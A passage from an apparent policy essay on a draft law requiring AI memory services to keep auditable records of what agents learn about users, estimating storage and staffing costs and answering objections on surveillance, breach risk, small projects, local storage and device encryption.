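which is 36.5 MB a year. Entries of this size have enough room for the clinic's case. The receptionist's instruction and the resulting rule take up about 150 bytes together, which leaves 350 for the earlier rule, the time and the other details.

A service with a million such users would hold 36.5 TB of records after a full year. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a plausible price for ordinary cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $8,800 a year, which is less than one cent per user, or less than three cents with three copies.

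Keeping more than the draft requires would greatly increase storage. An embedding of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes 4,096 bytes, so storing one with every change would add about 300 MB per user each year. Keeping the complete input to 200 model calls a day, at 40,000 bytes each, would take 2.9 GB a year, or 80 times as much as the memory history. It would also store the same private messages repeatedly.

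Staff time would probably cost more than storage. If one user in 100,000 prompted a disclosure each year, a service with a million users would handle ten. At 20 hours per disclosure and $100 an hour, that would cost $20,000 a year. Building the recorder might cost another $100,000, which is 10 cents per user for that service but $100 per user for one with a thousand users. These figures are illustrative, but the difference in cost per user explains why the draft has a size threshold. Based on these figures, privacy also seems to be a much bigger obstacle than storage.

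### Objections and replies

#### Mass surveillance

A duty to record what AI systems learn about people could create a surveillance system. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that a few companies dominate the market for computing, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a paradox in which the logs that make an agent accountable can also be a form of surveillance. A medical agent needs an audit trail because its mistakes can be serious, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients.

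The draft answers this partly by limiting access. Nobody could search across all users, and a court would have to approve each disclosure that the customer hadn't agreed to. Jenkins and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with layered records, selective disclosure, and different retention rules for routine data and evidence.

Clause 4 lets private users decide what to delete because excluding a fixed list of sensitive subjects wouldn't be enough. *What should AI forget?* draws on 146 people's accounts of information they had shared with an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. The 179 cases fell into 15 categories, including emotionally vulnerable experiences that conventional lists of sensitive data often miss.

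Some of the objection remains, because the service would keep overwritten text about many people who had done nothing wrong, and a later government could widen access. The EU's 2006 directive stood for eight years before a court struck it down. The law should therefore expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.

#### Breach risk

A history of old memories gives thieves another target and contains material that people thought was gone. If the software replaces ten memories a month for one user, a 12-month history holds up to 120 old versions, and a three-month history holds up to 30. Encrypting these versions with the customer's key prevents someone who breaks into the service from reading them, unless they also steal the key.

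A plain digest doesn't keep a short, predictable sentence secret, because a thief can calculate digests for thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. The service should therefore mix a random value into each digest and destroy that value when it erases the text. If the service erases text by destroying its encryption key, it must also destroy any master key that could recreate that key. *Agent Flight Recorder* makes this point about its own design and leaves open whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR, since that depends partly on what the remaining details reveal.

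#### Burden on small projects

The draft exempts people who only publish free software, because they neither store other people's memory nor sell a framework. Volunteers shouldn't need a legal department to publish a memory program. They could still adopt the standard recorder if somebody else wrote and maintained it. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose free, automatic certificates helped spread secure web connections.

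The threshold leaves a gap, since a service with 5,000 users can still do serious harm. Clause 1 closes part of it by covering small companies that market to sensitive sectors. Closing the rest would depend on contracts and courts, which can already order a small company to produce whatever records it has.

#### Movement to local storage

Some operators, especially those with something to hide, would move their memory to their own machines to avoid the duty. But a hosted service saves work, and a cost of a few cents per user is unlikely to make most businesses leave. A clinic that did move would still be accountable to its patients and the courts, and its local files could contain more evidence than a memory service's export.

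Built-in recorders would help with cooperative users who run their own agents. *Right to History* argues that people should have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what an agent did on their hardware. Such a record gives users a reason to keep the recorder on, for example to show that an agent acted against their instructions. But a recorder would not ensure that records are kept if it runs on the machine of an anonymous operator who is willing to destroy it.

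#### Device encryption

A phone maker can't disclose text that only the user's device can decrypt. A law could require the maker to keep a second key, but anyone who stole or misused that key could read every user's data. This requirement would harm security far more than it would help audits.

The draft instead requires a recorder and an export tool that work with the user's own key. Microsoft's Recall export in Europe shows that a company can build such a tool without being able to read the data. If the user refuses, the auditor may need a court order, and courts' powers to make people unlock their devices differ between countries. Some evidence will stay out of reach, like a paper diary in a safe that its owner won't open.
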